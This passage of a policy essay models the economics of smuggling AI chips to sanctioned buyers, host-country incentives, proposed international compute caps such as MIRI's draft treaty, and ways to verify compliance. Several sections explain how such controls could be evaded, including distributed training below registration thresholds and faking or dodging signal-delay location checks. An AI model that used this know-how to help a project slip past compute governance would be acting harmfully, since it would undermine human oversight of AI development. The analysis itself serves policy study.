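In Early's theory, a premium draws traders to sanctioned countries, and that premium is part of the gap between *R* and *C*. A government that wants to stop the trade can try to raise *q*, *d* or *F*.

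### Two reported chip deals

Epoch AI lists two smuggling deals for which journalists reported both the cost of the chips and the resale price. Ignoring penalties for now, the formula gives these results:

| | Larger deal | Smaller deal |
|---|---:|---:|
| Chips | 4,800 | About 2,000 |
| Cost | $180 million | $50 million |
| Resale price | $230 million | $103 million |
| Cost per chip | $37,500 | $25,000 |
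| Resale price per chip | About $48,000 | About $51,500 |
| Break-even seizure rate | 22% | 51% |

The resale prices per chip were similar, so most of the difference comes from what the chips cost. The larger order may have been for more expensive servers, or an earlier middleman may already have added a markup. If smuggled chips typically resell for 1.5 to 2 times the server maker's price, as Epoch AI suggests, the break-even rate is between 33 and 50 percent.

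Several middlemen usually share that markup. Suppose that in the smaller deal, a purchaser in Malaysia paid the $50 million and sold the servers to a broker for $65 million, and the broker sold them to a Chinese reseller for $85 million. The three companies' break-even rates would be 23, 24 and 17 percent, all far below the 51 percent for the deal as a whole. But each company risks its money only while it owns the servers, so whoever owns them at the border needs the largest share of the markup. A broker who works on commission and never buys the servers can lose only the commission, and so has little reason to worry about seizures.

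Epoch AI assumes that investigators or journalists detect 25 percent of smuggling. That figure includes schemes discovered long after the chips arrived, so it relates more to *d* than to *q* and should not be compared with the rates above. Nobody has published a seizure rate for AI chips.

Many attempts also fail before the smuggler has spent much. Prosecutors allege that three people ordered 750 servers for $170 million in October 2023 through sham customers in Thailand. According to Gerut (2026), in *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*, a company's compliance checks stopped the order. The group then allegedly tried to order another 500 servers, which also failed. A buyer whose order fails has lost little more than the time spent forging documents, so it can keep trying until a seller is careless.

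### What penalties add

In February 2026 the chip equipment maker Applied Materials agreed to pay $252 million for illegally shipping $126 million worth of equipment to China through a Korean subsidiary. That is twice the value of the goods, which is also the usual maximum for a civil penalty under US export law. If a chip reseller faced the same penalty on its resale price, *F* would equal 2*R*, and the formula would become:

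break-even *q* = 1 − *C*/*R* − 2*d*

Each percentage point of punishment risk then lowers the reseller's break-even seizure rate by two points. Even if officials never seized anything, the larger deal would become unprofitable once *d* exceeded 11 percent, and the smaller one once it exceeded 26 percent. Penalties of this size would therefore be a serious deterrent if resellers expected to pay them.

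Most of the penalty money so far has come from companies that are easy to find. Gerut reports that the Bureau of Industry and Security announced nearly $420 million in penalties and forfeitures over semiconductor technology for China in the twelve months to May 2026. Two of the large cases involved companies that had not resold AI chips. Applied Materials accounts for 60 percent of the total, and the American company Cadence agreed to pay $95 million because employees had passed chip design technology to a Chinese university.

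The penalties look small compared with the value of the trade. According to Epoch AI, the Financial Times reported that smugglers moved more than $1 billion worth of AI chips into China between April and July 2025. If that figure was the resale value and the usual markup applied, the middlemen made roughly $330 million to $500 million in about three months.

Smugglers also have time to spend the money, because most investigations take years. At a hypothetical interest rate of 10 percent, a fine due in five years costs a company only 62 percent as much as one due today. In the meantime, the owners can empty the company's bank account. Prosecutors in Florida allege that two men used a fake property company in Tampa to ship 400 older Nvidia chips to China. However large the fine, a court can collect only what such a company still has. A prison sentence is harder to avoid, at least for people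 American police can arrest.

The risk to suppliers may be rising. For 2027 the Trump administration requested $450 million and 1,077 positions for the bureau, which would double the number of people working on export controls. But more staff would help less against middlemen who live in countries that won't extradite them.

### Why new companies take the risk

A company that investigators catch can lose its lawful business as well, because banks close its accounts and suppliers stop selling to it. If *L* is the value of that business, the calculation becomes:

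expected profit = (1 − *q*)*R* − *C* − *d*(*F* + *L*)

With a hypothetical 10 percent chance of seizure, the smaller of the two deals has an expected profit of $42.7 million before any punishment. The table shows how likely punishment would have to be for each of three hypothetical companies to turn the deal down. The amounts in the two middle columns are hypothetical, except the distributor's penalty, which is twice the resale price.

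| Hypothetical company | Value of lawful business | Penalty it could pay | Chance of punishment that stops the deal |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Established distributor | $1 billion | $206 million | 3.5% |
| Young cloud company | $50 million | $20 million | 61% |
| Shell company | None | $1 million | Never stops it |

The established distributor also has other customers for the servers. If it could resell the larger order lawfully at the 10 percent margin that a server maker like Supermicro has earned, it would receive $200 million without any risk. The illegal sale would bring in only $30 million more. Having this alternative lowers the distributor's break-even seizure rate from 22 to 13 percent, but a company that exists only to smuggle has no lawful sales to fall back on.

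Raising fines does little to deter shell companies, because they already can't pay the existing ones. Governments can do more by making it hard for new companies to place big orders, for example by requiring a large deposit or a licence that depends on a long record of lawful business. Either would give a new company something to lose, though it would also keep out honest new cloud companies.

The gains and losses from a sale can fall on different people, but the calculation treats a company as one person. A sales manager may get a bonus for a large order while the shareholders bear the loss if it turns out to be illegal. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors charged people linked to the company rather than the company itself. *L* may have been enormous for Supermicro, but it deters an employee only if he expects to lose his own job or shares.

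A smuggler's risk of exposure grows with each deal. If each deal had a hypothetical 5 percent chance of exposure, a company that did 20 deals would have a 64 percent chance of being exposed at least once, and investigators could then examine all its earlier deals. This favours companies that do a few large deals and then close.

### The sums for a data centre

The chips for a hypothetical data centre with 10,000 H100s would cost about $250 million, based on a 2025 estimate by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, that 50,000 H100s would cost about $1.25 billion, or $25,000 each (*The AI Diffusion Framework*). The site would need around 15 megawatts of power, so construction would add $150 million at an assumed $10 million per megawatt. Running costs are assumed to be $50 million a year.

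In early September 2026, an H100 rented for $3.28 an hour and a newer B200 for $6.75, according to data from the trading platform Ornn reported in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026). If customers used 80 percent of the hypothetical centre's capacity at the H100 price, it would earn about $230 million a year in rent, or $180 million after running costs, and recover its $400 million in a little over two years. A month earlier, an H100 rented for only $2.69 an hour, and at that rate recovery would take almost three years.

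A data centre that can earn this much lawfully has no need of a sanctioned customer. What tempts the operator is the extra rent, *P*, that such a customer would pay. Against this it has to weigh the chance *h*, in any year, that the United States or another enforcer finds out. It would then lose *I*, a year's lawful earnings while the building stands idle, and *G*, the value of future expansion for which it can no longer buy chips. Serving the customer pays if:

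*P* > *h*(*I* + *G*)

Suppose the sanctioned project offers a hypothetical 25 percent above the market rent, or about $58 million extra a year. An operator with no plans to expand would risk only the $180 million, so it would accept as long as the annual risk of losing it was below 32 percent. An operator that also risked losing expansion plans worth a hypothetical $500 million would refuse if the annual risk was above about 8 percent.

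The threat of "no further chips" is weaker if old chips keep their value. Nvidia launched the H100 in 2022, yet in September 2026 renting one still cost about half as much as renting a B200, and the price was rising because companies couldn't get enough newer chips. An operator cut off from Nvidia could therefore keep earning money from its existing chips for years, until too many of them failed.

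Empty capacity makes a banned customer more attractive. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reported on 30 November 2026 that a sudden surplus had appeared in recent weeks. Suppose half of the operator's lawful customers left and the sanctioned project offered to replace them at the ordinary rent of $3.28. Serving it would add about $90 million a year after running costs. The operator's lawful earnings would have fallen to the same amount, so it would also have less to lose. Even with its $500 million expansion plans, it would now accept a risk of up to 15 percent a year, almost twice as much as before. In practice the surplus would also make expanding less valuable, so the operator might accept even more risk.

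Some operators in Southeast Asia may soon face this choice. In 2025 CSIS expected ByteDance to be leasing 628 megawatts of capacity in Malaysia by 2027, about 18 percent of the country's projected total. A former manager of a Malaysian data centre project told The Straits Times that some operators had signed up for large amounts of electricity and reserved half of it for Chinese customers. According to *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026), he also said that up to half of the capacity already under contract in Southeast Asia may never materialise because of the November rule on remote access. He spoke anonymously, and nobody has confirmed the figure.

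Lenders may refuse to finance a data centre for a sanctioned project before its operator has to choose whether to serve it. A property consultant in Johor told Mustaffa that projects could struggle to find money if they rely mainly on Chinese tenants or can't show how they would meet the American rules. Malaysia's data centre industry faced doubts about financing and returns even before the rule, according to The Star's *Potential US curb damper on DC boom* (2026). A bank that has lent $300 million against a building could lose money if the building stands idle, but gets no share of the premium a sanctioned tenant would pay, so it is more cautious than the owner. Lenders' caution offers no protection if the sanctioned project, or a government behind it, pays for the building.

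### What a host country gets

A government has to consider more than one company's profit. Its expected gain from letting a sanctioned project operate on its territory might look like this:

expected gain = *T* + *M* + *A* − *sL* − *xkD*

*T* is the local income and tax from the project. *M* is the government's political gain, and *A* is the value of any access to the AI that the project produces. *L* is now the country's loss if foreign governments punish it, which they do with probability *s*. The last term is the country's share of the danger. In it, *k* is how much the country's help raises the chance of a disaster, *D* is the damage a disaster would do to the whole world, and *x* is the country's share of that damage.

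The best figures for *T* and *L* come from Malaysia. Its investment authority approved 123.5 billion ringgit (about $30 billion) of data centre and cloud projects in the first nine months of 2026, according to Mustaffa. That was 35 percent of all approved investment in the country, which Xinhua's *Malaysia's approved investments rise 20.7 pct in first 9 months of 2026* (2026) puts at 350.4 billion ringgit. The share was almost 44 percent in the first half of the year, according to BusinessToday's *Malaysia’s Approved Investment Up 11% To RM218 Billion, 99,030 Jobs Created* (2026). In 2025 the authority approved 152.9 billion ringgit for information and communication, a wider category dominated by digital projects such as data centres, out of a national total of 431.1 billion.

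Approvals are a poor measure of what Malaysia earns from data centres. TechNode Global reports a projection that data centres would add 14.1 billion ringgit, about $3.6 billion, to the country's economy in 2025. That is less than 1 percent of GDP.

The ASEAN+3 Macroeconomic Research Office estimates in *Data Center Boom in Malaysia* (2026) that only about 30 percent of the value added from building and equipping data centres stays in the country, mostly in construction. The share is probably lower for a centre full of AI chips, because imported chips make up more of its cost. Malaysia keeps around 70 percent of the value of running the centres, mainly through rent and utilities.

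The tax Malaysia collects is modest too. Under one incentive scheme, a new data centre company can pay 10 or 15 percent tax on its income instead of the standard 24 percent. Alternatively, it can claim an allowance worth 60 or 100 percent of its capital spending. With the allowance, a company that buys a billion dollars' worth of chips may pay very little tax for years.

Data centres also create few jobs. AMRO says most have only 30 to 50 permanent staff once they open. The trade ministry counts 3,693 skilled jobs from data centre investment since 2021, according to MayCham's *MITI*. It also expected 1,429 jobs from 25 projects that received incentives, according to BusinessToday's *Malaysia Records 143 Data Centre Projects Since 2021 Valued At RM144 Billion* (2025), though the two counts may overlap. The authority expects 64,555 jobs from the manufacturing projects that Malaysia approved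 in the first half of 2026, which cost about half as much as the data centre and cloud projects.

The investment authority's chairman, Tengku Zafrul Abdul Aziz, replies that data centres, like motorways, should not be judged by how many people they employ (The Star's *Data centres generate wider indirect economic spillover benefits* (2026)). Local companies may indeed benefit from nearby computing power, and AMRO expects indirect jobs in maintenance and repair. But a sanctioned project that used its chips only for its own training runs would use electricity and water without offering local companies any computing power.

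Suppose a sanctioned project offered to rent a large data centre in Malaysia and spend a hypothetical $200 million a year running it. At AMRO's rate, Malaysia would keep about $140 million of that. A hypothetical $30 million in tax would bring *T* to about $170 million a year. If the United States then cut off Malaysia's chip supply, and the data centre industry's contribution to the economy fell by a hypothetical half, the country would lose about $1.8 billion a year. On these figures alone, hosting the project pays only if the chance of punishment is below about 10 percent.

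Secondary sanctions on Malaysian banks could cost far more, as the fall in Turkey's trade with Russia suggests. Malaysia would also put other American investment at risk. The United States was its largest source of approved foreign investment in the first nine months of 2026, with about 60 billion ringgit, compared with around 38 billion each from China and Singapore.

Malaysia's behaviour is consistent with this calculation. After the United States blacklisted Megaspeed and six related companies in November, the trade ministry had data centre operators told not to host them, rent them space or provide them with services. The trade minister was more careful about accusing anyone of re-exporting chips, saying that Malaysia had received no evidence of it and would need to see the shipping documents, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. Malaysia loses little by cutting ties with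 seven companies, but an investigation that confirmed large-scale smuggling could damage the whole industry.

But compliance weakens one of Malaysia's attractions for investors. AMRO lists the country's neutrality between the United States and China among the reasons they chose it, and each concession to Washington makes it look less neutral.

#### Politics and a copy of the model

A government might accept a loss on *T* and *L* for the sake of *M* or *A*. If Malaysia faced a 50 percent chance of punishment in the example above, it would need political benefits or access to the AI worth more than about $720 million a year. That is a lot for a trading country with good relations on both sides, but perhaps not for a government that, like the black knights in Early's theory, already sees the sender as an enemy.

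Access may be the more important of the two, because copying a finished model's weights costs the project almost nothing. The copy could be worth more than any rent to a country that could never have trained such a model, and a payment in weights doesn't go through a bank that might refuse it. The Biden administration's Diffusion Rule would have controlled exports of some advanced models' weights, but the November 2026 rule formally abolished that control, according to Morrison Foerster.

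Criticising the Diffusion Rule in 2025, CSIS predicted that countries with money and AI ambitions would resent depending on Washington's goodwill for chips, and that some might together develop a more modest alternative to American technology. A government that feels deliberately held back will put a higher value on a model that nobody can take away. An AI limit that shared the benefits of permitted AI with smaller countries would reduce *A*, because those countries would have less to gain from a banned project.

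*L* also varies widely between countries. A country with no data centre industry has no chip supply to lose, just as a shell company has no lawful business to lose. But such a country would probably have to build the power supply and bring in engineers, which would make it a slower and more expensive host.

### Why one willing supplier may be enough

Suppose that a sanctioned project could approach 30 suppliers, and that each would refuse with a probability of 95 percent, independently of the others. Both numbers are hypothetical. The chance that all of them refuse is 0.95 multiplied by itself 30 times, or about 21 percent:

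chance that at least one agrees = 1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 79%

To reduce the chance that at least one supplier agrees to 10 percent, each would have to refuse with a probability of about 99.65 percent. If there were only 10 possible suppliers, each refusing with the original probability of 95 percent, the chance that at least one agreed would be 40 percent. It may therefore be easier to reduce the number of companies that can supply the chips than to make every one of them almost perfectly reliable.

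**Independence.** Real suppliers' decisions depend on one another. They use the same banks, read the same news and buy from the same chip maker, so they all become more cautious when enforcement is strict. Suppose, again hypothetically, that enforcement is equally likely to be strict or lax, and that each supplier's probability of refusing is 99.5 percent if it is strict and 90.5 percent if it is lax. The average probability of refusing is still 95 percent, but the chance that at least one supplier agrees is about 14 percent under strict enforcement and 95 percent under lax enforcement, or 54 percent overall.

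But competition makes it more likely that some supplier will agree, because a project that 20 suppliers have refused can offer the next one more money. For example, if each of the last ten of 30 suppliers had only an 85 percent chance of refusing, the chance that at least one of the 30 agreed would rise to 93 percent.

A willing supplier may have too few chips for the project. If only three of the 30 were large enough to serve it, and each refused with a probability of 95 percent, the chance of finding one would be about 14 percent. If the project needed any three of the 30 to agree, the chance would be about 19 percent. Large orders also attract attention, and the suppliers able to fill them often have the most lawful business to lose. The simple calculation therefore overstates the chance that a project needing tens of thousands of chips could get them, but it is about right for one that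 needs a few hundred.

The 95 percent figure also averages over suppliers with very different motives. A hostile government may help at a loss, and some companies would refuse at any price because they think the project is wrong. If 29 suppliers would never agree and one certainly would, the average refusal rate is almost 97 percent, but the project is sure to succeed once it finds the willing one.

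### When would a supplier fear the project too much to help it?

The suppliers of smuggled chips and North Korean coal had little reason to fear that their customers would harm them, but a company that supplied a dangerous AI project might help cause a disaster that would reach its own country. The last term of the government's calculation, *xkD*, represents this harm, and a company can make the same calculation for its owners.

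In a hypothetical case, a company would make $50 million from a deal, and a disaster would cost its owners everything they have, including their lives, which they value at $500 million in total. Acting purely out of self-interest, they would refuse only if they believed that their help raised the chance of disaster by more than 10 percentage points. If their government stood to gain $1.25 billion over the project's lifetime and lose $5 trillion in a disaster, it should refuse if the increase were more than 0.025 points, or 1 in 4,000. For the world as a whole, with the same gain and $1,000 trillion to lose, the threshold would be 1 in 800,000. Different amounts would be unlikely to change which threshold is highest and which is lowest, because the supplier keeps its profit while most of the harm falls on others.

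A government therefore has reason, even without foreign pressure, to stop its companies from making deals they would find attractive. Dubai had no such reason to stop its trade with Iran. A government's incentives change if the officials who decide also receive the money. A ruler who takes a large share of the project's payments and thinks mainly about his own safety will judge the deal more as the company would than by the country's interests.

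Suppliers may also reason that the project will find someone else if they refuse. Suppose a government with the 1 in 4,000 threshold believes that the project, once supplied, would raise the chance of disaster by a hypothetical 1 in 1,000. It would refuse if it were the only possible supplier. But if each of 29 other suppliers has a 5 percent chance of agreeing, there is a 77 percent chance that the project gets its chips anyway. The government's help then makes a difference in only 23 percent of cases and raises the danger by about 1 in 4,400. Because that is below its threshold, the government agrees to supply the project.

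The same government would refuse if it expected the others to refuse too. An agreement can therefore help even without penalties, by giving each member good reason to believe that its own refusal matters. Conversely, news of one defection makes the next one easier to justify.

Disagreement about the danger is harder to deal with. Suppose 30 governments study the project and estimate the risk differently. If their estimates are right on average, most will be roughly correct and will refuse to supply it, but the project needs only the help of the government that most underestimates the danger. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. The project will look for such a government and tell it that the others are exaggerating. Shared evidence, such as joint tests by several countries' experts, would narrow the range of estimates.

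Fear could even make a government more willing to help. If it believes someone will build the banned system anyway, it may prefer to have the chips on its own territory, where it can inspect them, demand a copy of the model and switch off the power. A government that expects a rival to gain a decisive advantage could reason the same way. Such governments may care more about a credible promise that nobody else is building the system than about the size of the penalty.

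## How much evasion a limit on AI could withstand

A government that restricts chips to stay ahead of a rival can tolerate some smuggling, because smuggled chips shorten its lead without ending it. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips had raised China's total compute by about half by the end of 2025. If that total would otherwise quadruple each year (an illustrative rate), smuggling put China three to four months ahead of where it would have been.

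A ban on training AI models above a certain size can withstand less evasion, because a single illegal run can defeat its purpose. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, compare such a ban with the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The treaty generally gets credit for keeping the number of nuclear states low, even though India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea built nuclear weapons. They would count a similar record on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at every mental task) as failure, because its creation "cannot be allowed to happen even once".

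That standard follows from their belief that one superintelligence, built anywhere with today's methods, could kill everyone. Someone who worries mainly about AI-assisted fraud could accept a ban that stops nine out of ten large training runs. Even people who share the belief needn't treat every breach as a catastrophe, because Scher and colleagues set their cap below the level they expect to be dangerous. Their ban could withstand small breaches for as long as that margin lasts.

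### Proposed caps and their rules for suppliers

Scher and colleagues belong to the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit. They concede that their draft agreement has too little political support today. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition of states. Members would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations, and any further training of an existing model that uses more than 10²³. Smaller runs above 10²² operations would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Members would also have to keep every cluster larger than 16 H100e, worth about $500,000 in 2025, in a declared and monitored facility.

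The draft is also meant to cut off suppliers. Members would normally approve sales of AI chips to one another and refuse them to anyone outside the coalition. They would halt production at any AI chip factory whose output inspectors couldn't track. Selling chip-making equipment, even to another member, would require the consent of the coalition's executive council, because a member could build up its own chip industry and then withdraw. Members also couldn't fund or host banned research, or supply chips for it. That clause would cover even a company in one country whose employee in a second country operates chips in a third.

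Outsiders could still rent chips in member countries, under the same monitoring as everyone else, though Scher and colleagues suggest that members could ban this too. Only members could buy chips freely, which would give countries a reason to join.

The trade rules bind only members. If an outside country resold chips to a banned project, the coalition would have to fall back on economic sanctions and, as a last resort, "protective actions" against the project, which could include sabotage, chip seizures and military strikes.

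The draft also shares a weakness with the UN sanctions on North Korea. The executive council would have to agree unanimously to inspect a suspicious site, and its only members at first would be the United States and China. Either could therefore block an inspection of its own territory, leaving the other to rely on its intelligence services.

*Keep the Future Human* (2023), by Anthony Aguirre, proposes a similar arrangement under an agency modelled on the IAEA. The agency and its members would agree on a limit on computation. Members would give the limit legal force and use export controls to keep high-end chips from non-members. The agency could lower the limit if better algorithms allowed developers to do more with the same amount of computation.

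Existing laws use such thresholds without banning the models that exceed them. The EU's AI Act requires safety evaluations of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and California's SB 53 requires reporting for models trained with more than 10²⁶.

### The number of chips it takes to break a cap

The amount of training that a set of chips can do is:

operations = chips × operations per second × share of capacity used × seconds

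An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second at 16-bit precision. If 1,000 of them train a model for 100 days and use 40 percent of their capacity, they perform:

1,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations

This is three and a half times MIRI's cap. The 660,000 H100e that Epoch AI estimates smugglers had brought into China could perform about 2.3 × 10²⁷ operations in the same time, or 2,300 times the cap.

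The table applies the same formula to other thresholds and to some well-known models. The models' figures come from *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026), and those for GPT-4 and GPT-5 are Epoch AI's estimates.

| Threshold or model | Operations | H100s needed for 100 days | Share of 660,000 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MIRI's cap on further training | 10²³ | 29 | 0.004% |
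| MIRI's cap on new models | 10²⁴ | 290 | 0.04% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 950 | 0.1% |
| EU threshold | 10²⁵ | 2,900 | 0.4% |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 6,100 | 0.9% |
| Meta's Llama 3.1-405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 11,000 | 1.7% |
| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 19,000 | 2.9% |
| California threshold | 10²⁶ | 29,000 | 4.4% |

The smuggled chips could in theory have trained about 35 models of GPT-5's size in 100 days, but they belong to many owners, who also need them to serve customers. GPT-5 dates from 2025, and newer models may have taken more training.

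MIRI's cap leaves almost no room for leaks. Epoch AI's figures imply that the world had around 22 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025. Inspectors who relied on counting chips would have to account for all but one in every 76,000 of them. The American rule of November 2026 can tolerate more because it is meant to slow a rival down. It lets a Chinese company rent about 760 H100s from one data centre, which could reach MIRI's cap in 38 days.

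A higher cap would be easier to enforce, but it would permit more capable models. Reaching 10²⁶ operations in 100 days would take 29,000 H100s, which would draw about 43 megawatts at 1.5 kilowatts per chip. The 290 chips that could break MIRI's cap would draw less than half a megawatt, which an ordinary commercial building might use.

### What scattered chips can do

These calculations assume that all the chips are in one cluster. Ordinary training needs fast connections between chips, and modern data centres link their servers at 400 gigabits per second or more, thousands of times faster than a home internet connection. If a project had to spread its chips over 50 buildings and train in the ordinary way, the chips would be idle most of the time, waiting for data from one another.

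Distributed training reduces the waiting. Each site trains its own copy of the model for a number of steps and then sends the others a compressed summary of what has changed. The sites average these changes and continue from the result. But the copies drift apart between exchanges, and the average of two good solutions can be worse than either of them, so some of the work goes to waste:

useful computation = raw computation × efficiency

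In Rahman's simulations, the drift alone leaves 15 to 90 percent of the computation useful in most cases. At a hypothetical efficiency of 40 percent, a project would need about 725 scattered H100s to do the work of 290 in one cluster. Small sites also have too little memory for a large model, so projects would tend to train a small model for longer than is efficient, which wastes more computation.

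Rahman, who also works at MIRI, estimates that reaching 10²⁵ operations over ordinary internet connections would cost about three times as much as in a single data centre. Exceeding the 10²⁴ cap this way would be fairly cheap, but reaching 10²⁶ would take billions of dollars' worth of hardware. Rahman concludes that a determined developer could exceed every current or proposed threshold using clusters too small to need registration, even under the 16-chip limit in MIRI's own draft.

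The largest published run using this family of methods took 4.8 × 10²³ operations, about half of MIRI's cap and less than 1 percent of GPT-5's training. Rahman's efficiency estimates come mainly from experiments with at most 16 copies of a model. The conclusion about 10²⁴ operations is fairly safe, since that is only about twice the computation of the largest published run, but the conclusion about 10²⁶ is much more speculative.

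According to *The Closing Window* (2026), a training cap works only if dangerous models require large, monitored clusters and if models trained below the cap are harmless. Distributed training threatens the first condition. In response, governments could require owners to register smaller clusters, but inspectors would then have to intrude on many more people. Governments could also limit a cluster's memory as well as its speed, since memory determines how large a model the cluster can hold. MIRI's draft limits both and bans research into distributed methods that would help projects avoid monitoring.

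Watching internet traffic is less promising. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) describes a training run over the internet in which the sites exchanged results only once every 38 minutes, so a network operator may have little to notice.

### Compute compared with oil, coal and machine parts

AI chips come from far fewer sources than oil and coal, which dozens of countries sell, or bearings, which many countries make. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced processors. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the lithography machines that TSMC needs, and two or three companies dominate the market for the chips' fast memory. A coalition that included these companies' home countries could follow most new chips from the factory to the data centre, an advantage that no embargo on oil or coal has had.

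**Chinese substitutes.** Chinese factories replaced much of what Russia could no longer buy from the West, and they could also supply a banned AI project. Their chips are slower but still fast enough to break a low cap. By Rahman's figures, Huawei's Ascend 910C performs about 60 percent as many 16-bit operations per second as an H100. A CloudMatrix system, which contains 384 of these chips, could reach 10²⁴ operations in a little over four months at 40 percent utilization.

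ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese-made chips give China twice as much compute as smuggled chips do. This domestic supply undermines American export controls because China is their target and has strong reasons to expand production. MIRI's draft agreement would make China a founding member and put its chip factories under inspection, so a banned project elsewhere would have few places to buy chips. If an agreement left China out, such a project could buy Chinese chips, and policing smuggling would not stop the supply.

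**Servicing.** A state imposing sanctions can sometimes disable machinery it has exported by withholding spare parts, but this would do little to stop an AI project. When Meta trained Llama 3.1-405B on 16,384 H100s, it recorded one hardware failure for every 50,000 hours of chip use. At that rate, 1,000 chips would have about 48 failures in 100 days. Few failures seem to require a new chip. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) cites a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, where operators replaced about 0.45 percent of the chips a year. A project with competent technicians and a few spares could probably manage without Nvidia's servicing.

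A large data centre's power use and heat help investigators for as long as it runs, whereas a smuggled cargo of coal looks like any other once it has landed.

AI chips go out of date, unlike coal, because each year a dollar buys about 37 percent more AI computing power. A rival that depends on smuggled chips therefore has to keep smuggling new ones to keep up. Obsolescence does much less to protect a fixed cap, because an old chip still performs as many operations as it did when it was new.

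An agreement that slowed progress in chips would also keep old ones useful for longer. Rahman uses a simple formula for the longest training run worth starting:

longest run in years = 1 ÷ (growth rate of hardware + software + spending)

At present these continuous growth rates add up to about 2.7 a year, so the longest worthwhile run is four and a half months. A longer run would be overtaken by one that started later with better chips and methods. Rahman assumes that under a strict agreement the rates would add up to about 0.5, so a run of two years could be worthwhile. MIRI calculates that 16 H100s, the most that members could leave unmonitored, could reach 10²⁴ operations in that time if they worked efficiently. MIRI considers such a slow run somewhat impractical.

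An AI project needs the chips for only one successful run, since it can keep and copy the weights afterwards. North Korea, by contrast, burns its oil and soon needs another tanker, so its opponents get many chances to interfere. Many models' weights are already public, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations. MIRI's draft therefore has a separate, lower cap on further training.

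The computation needed to reach a given level of AI performance has fallen by a factor of about three each year, according to research that Scher and colleagues cite. If this continued, in less than four years a developer could match GPT-5 with only 10²⁴ operations. The draft therefore also bans research into more efficient training. That ban would probably be harder to enforce than the one on chips, since a few people with ordinary computers can do some of this research.

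### Ways to detect a banned project

Avellar and Grunewald rate how well several methods check where chips are and who is using them. The ratings are judgements, and only signal-delay checks seem to have had their accuracy measured.

| Method | Effectiveness | Measured accuracy | Whose consent it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-delay checks | High | Within 44 km for one AI chip; median error under 100 km for other computers | Chip owner |
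| On-site inspection | High | None known | Data centre, usually its government too |
| Remote video inspection | Medium | None known | Data centre |
| Customer identification | Medium | None known | Seller or cloud company |
| Satellite images | Not rated | None known | Nobody |
| Electricity records | Not rated | None known | Power company or its government |

#### Signal-delay checks

A trusted server sends a message to a chip, which signs its reply with a secret key, and the server measures how long the reply takes. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so:

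greatest possible distance in km = 200 × delay in milliseconds ÷ 2

If a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip within 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 500 kilometres away. It could be in Johor but not in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, because a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. A slow reply is much weaker evidence of where the chip is, since the network may be congested.

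*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) describes a test on a rented B200. The method placed the chip within 44 kilometres of its claimed data centre and rejected all 11 false locations. The test covered only one chip, however, and according to the paper, precision can range from the size of a city to that of a continent. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an unsigned memo, cites tests on ordinary networked computers with a median error of less than 100 kilometres. That is precise enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not always to place a data centre near a border in the right country.

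A check must also establish which chip replied. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026) tried to tell 24 Nvidia H200 chips apart by small differences in their hardware. The method generally worked, but the same chip occasionally gave quite different readings.

Signal-delay checks can't find a chip that is in a warehouse or switched off, and they don't detect whether a chip is being rented out. They also don't cover chips that lack the feature, such as those made by a country outside the agreement. A capable government might fake the timing with fast private connections or by taking over a trusted server. If a chip stops replying, officials have a reason to investigate but don't know where it is. *5G CATS* (2026) points out that most such systems only report a problem and leave someone else to act on it.

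Estimates of how soon the checks could be ready differ. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that they would take two to four years and be relatively imprecise. Avellar and Grunewald think about a year would be enough, with the trusted servers costing at most $12.5 million a year. Nvidia has built a version, but installing it would be optional, according to The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*, so smugglers would not install it.

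The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require exported AI chips to have a way to show that nobody has diverted them. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's staff privately told him the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

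Foreign customers' distrust may be a bigger obstacle than the engineering. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that Chinese authorities questioned the security of Nvidia's chips, apparently because of the bill, and that critics expect tracking to drive buyers to Huawei. This objection would be weaker if China had joined an agreement that required the same tracking in Huawei's chips.

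#### Inspections and samples

Inspectors can compare serial numbers with sales records and ask what the chips are for, but a determined operator can deceive them. The alleged decoy servers in the Supermicro case carried manufacturer's labels and serial numbers, and prosecutors say one conspirator posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Avellar and Grunewald therefore advise inspectors to check people's credentials and make sure the equipment works.

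Inspectors also tend to go where they expect to find something. The IAEA's visits to declared sites failed to reveal Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme in the late 1980s. Advance notice makes evasion easier. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the Act's March 2026 text mentions only "periodic" audits, which an operator could prepare for. Rehman has no legal training, but the wording seems to allow such preparation.

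Avellar and Grunewald suggest another kind of check, in which officials name randomly chosen chips and give the owner a day or two to deliver them to a nearby embassy. If a share *m* of the chips is missing and officials ask for *n* of them, then:

chance of discovering the gap = 1 − (1 − *m*)ⁿ

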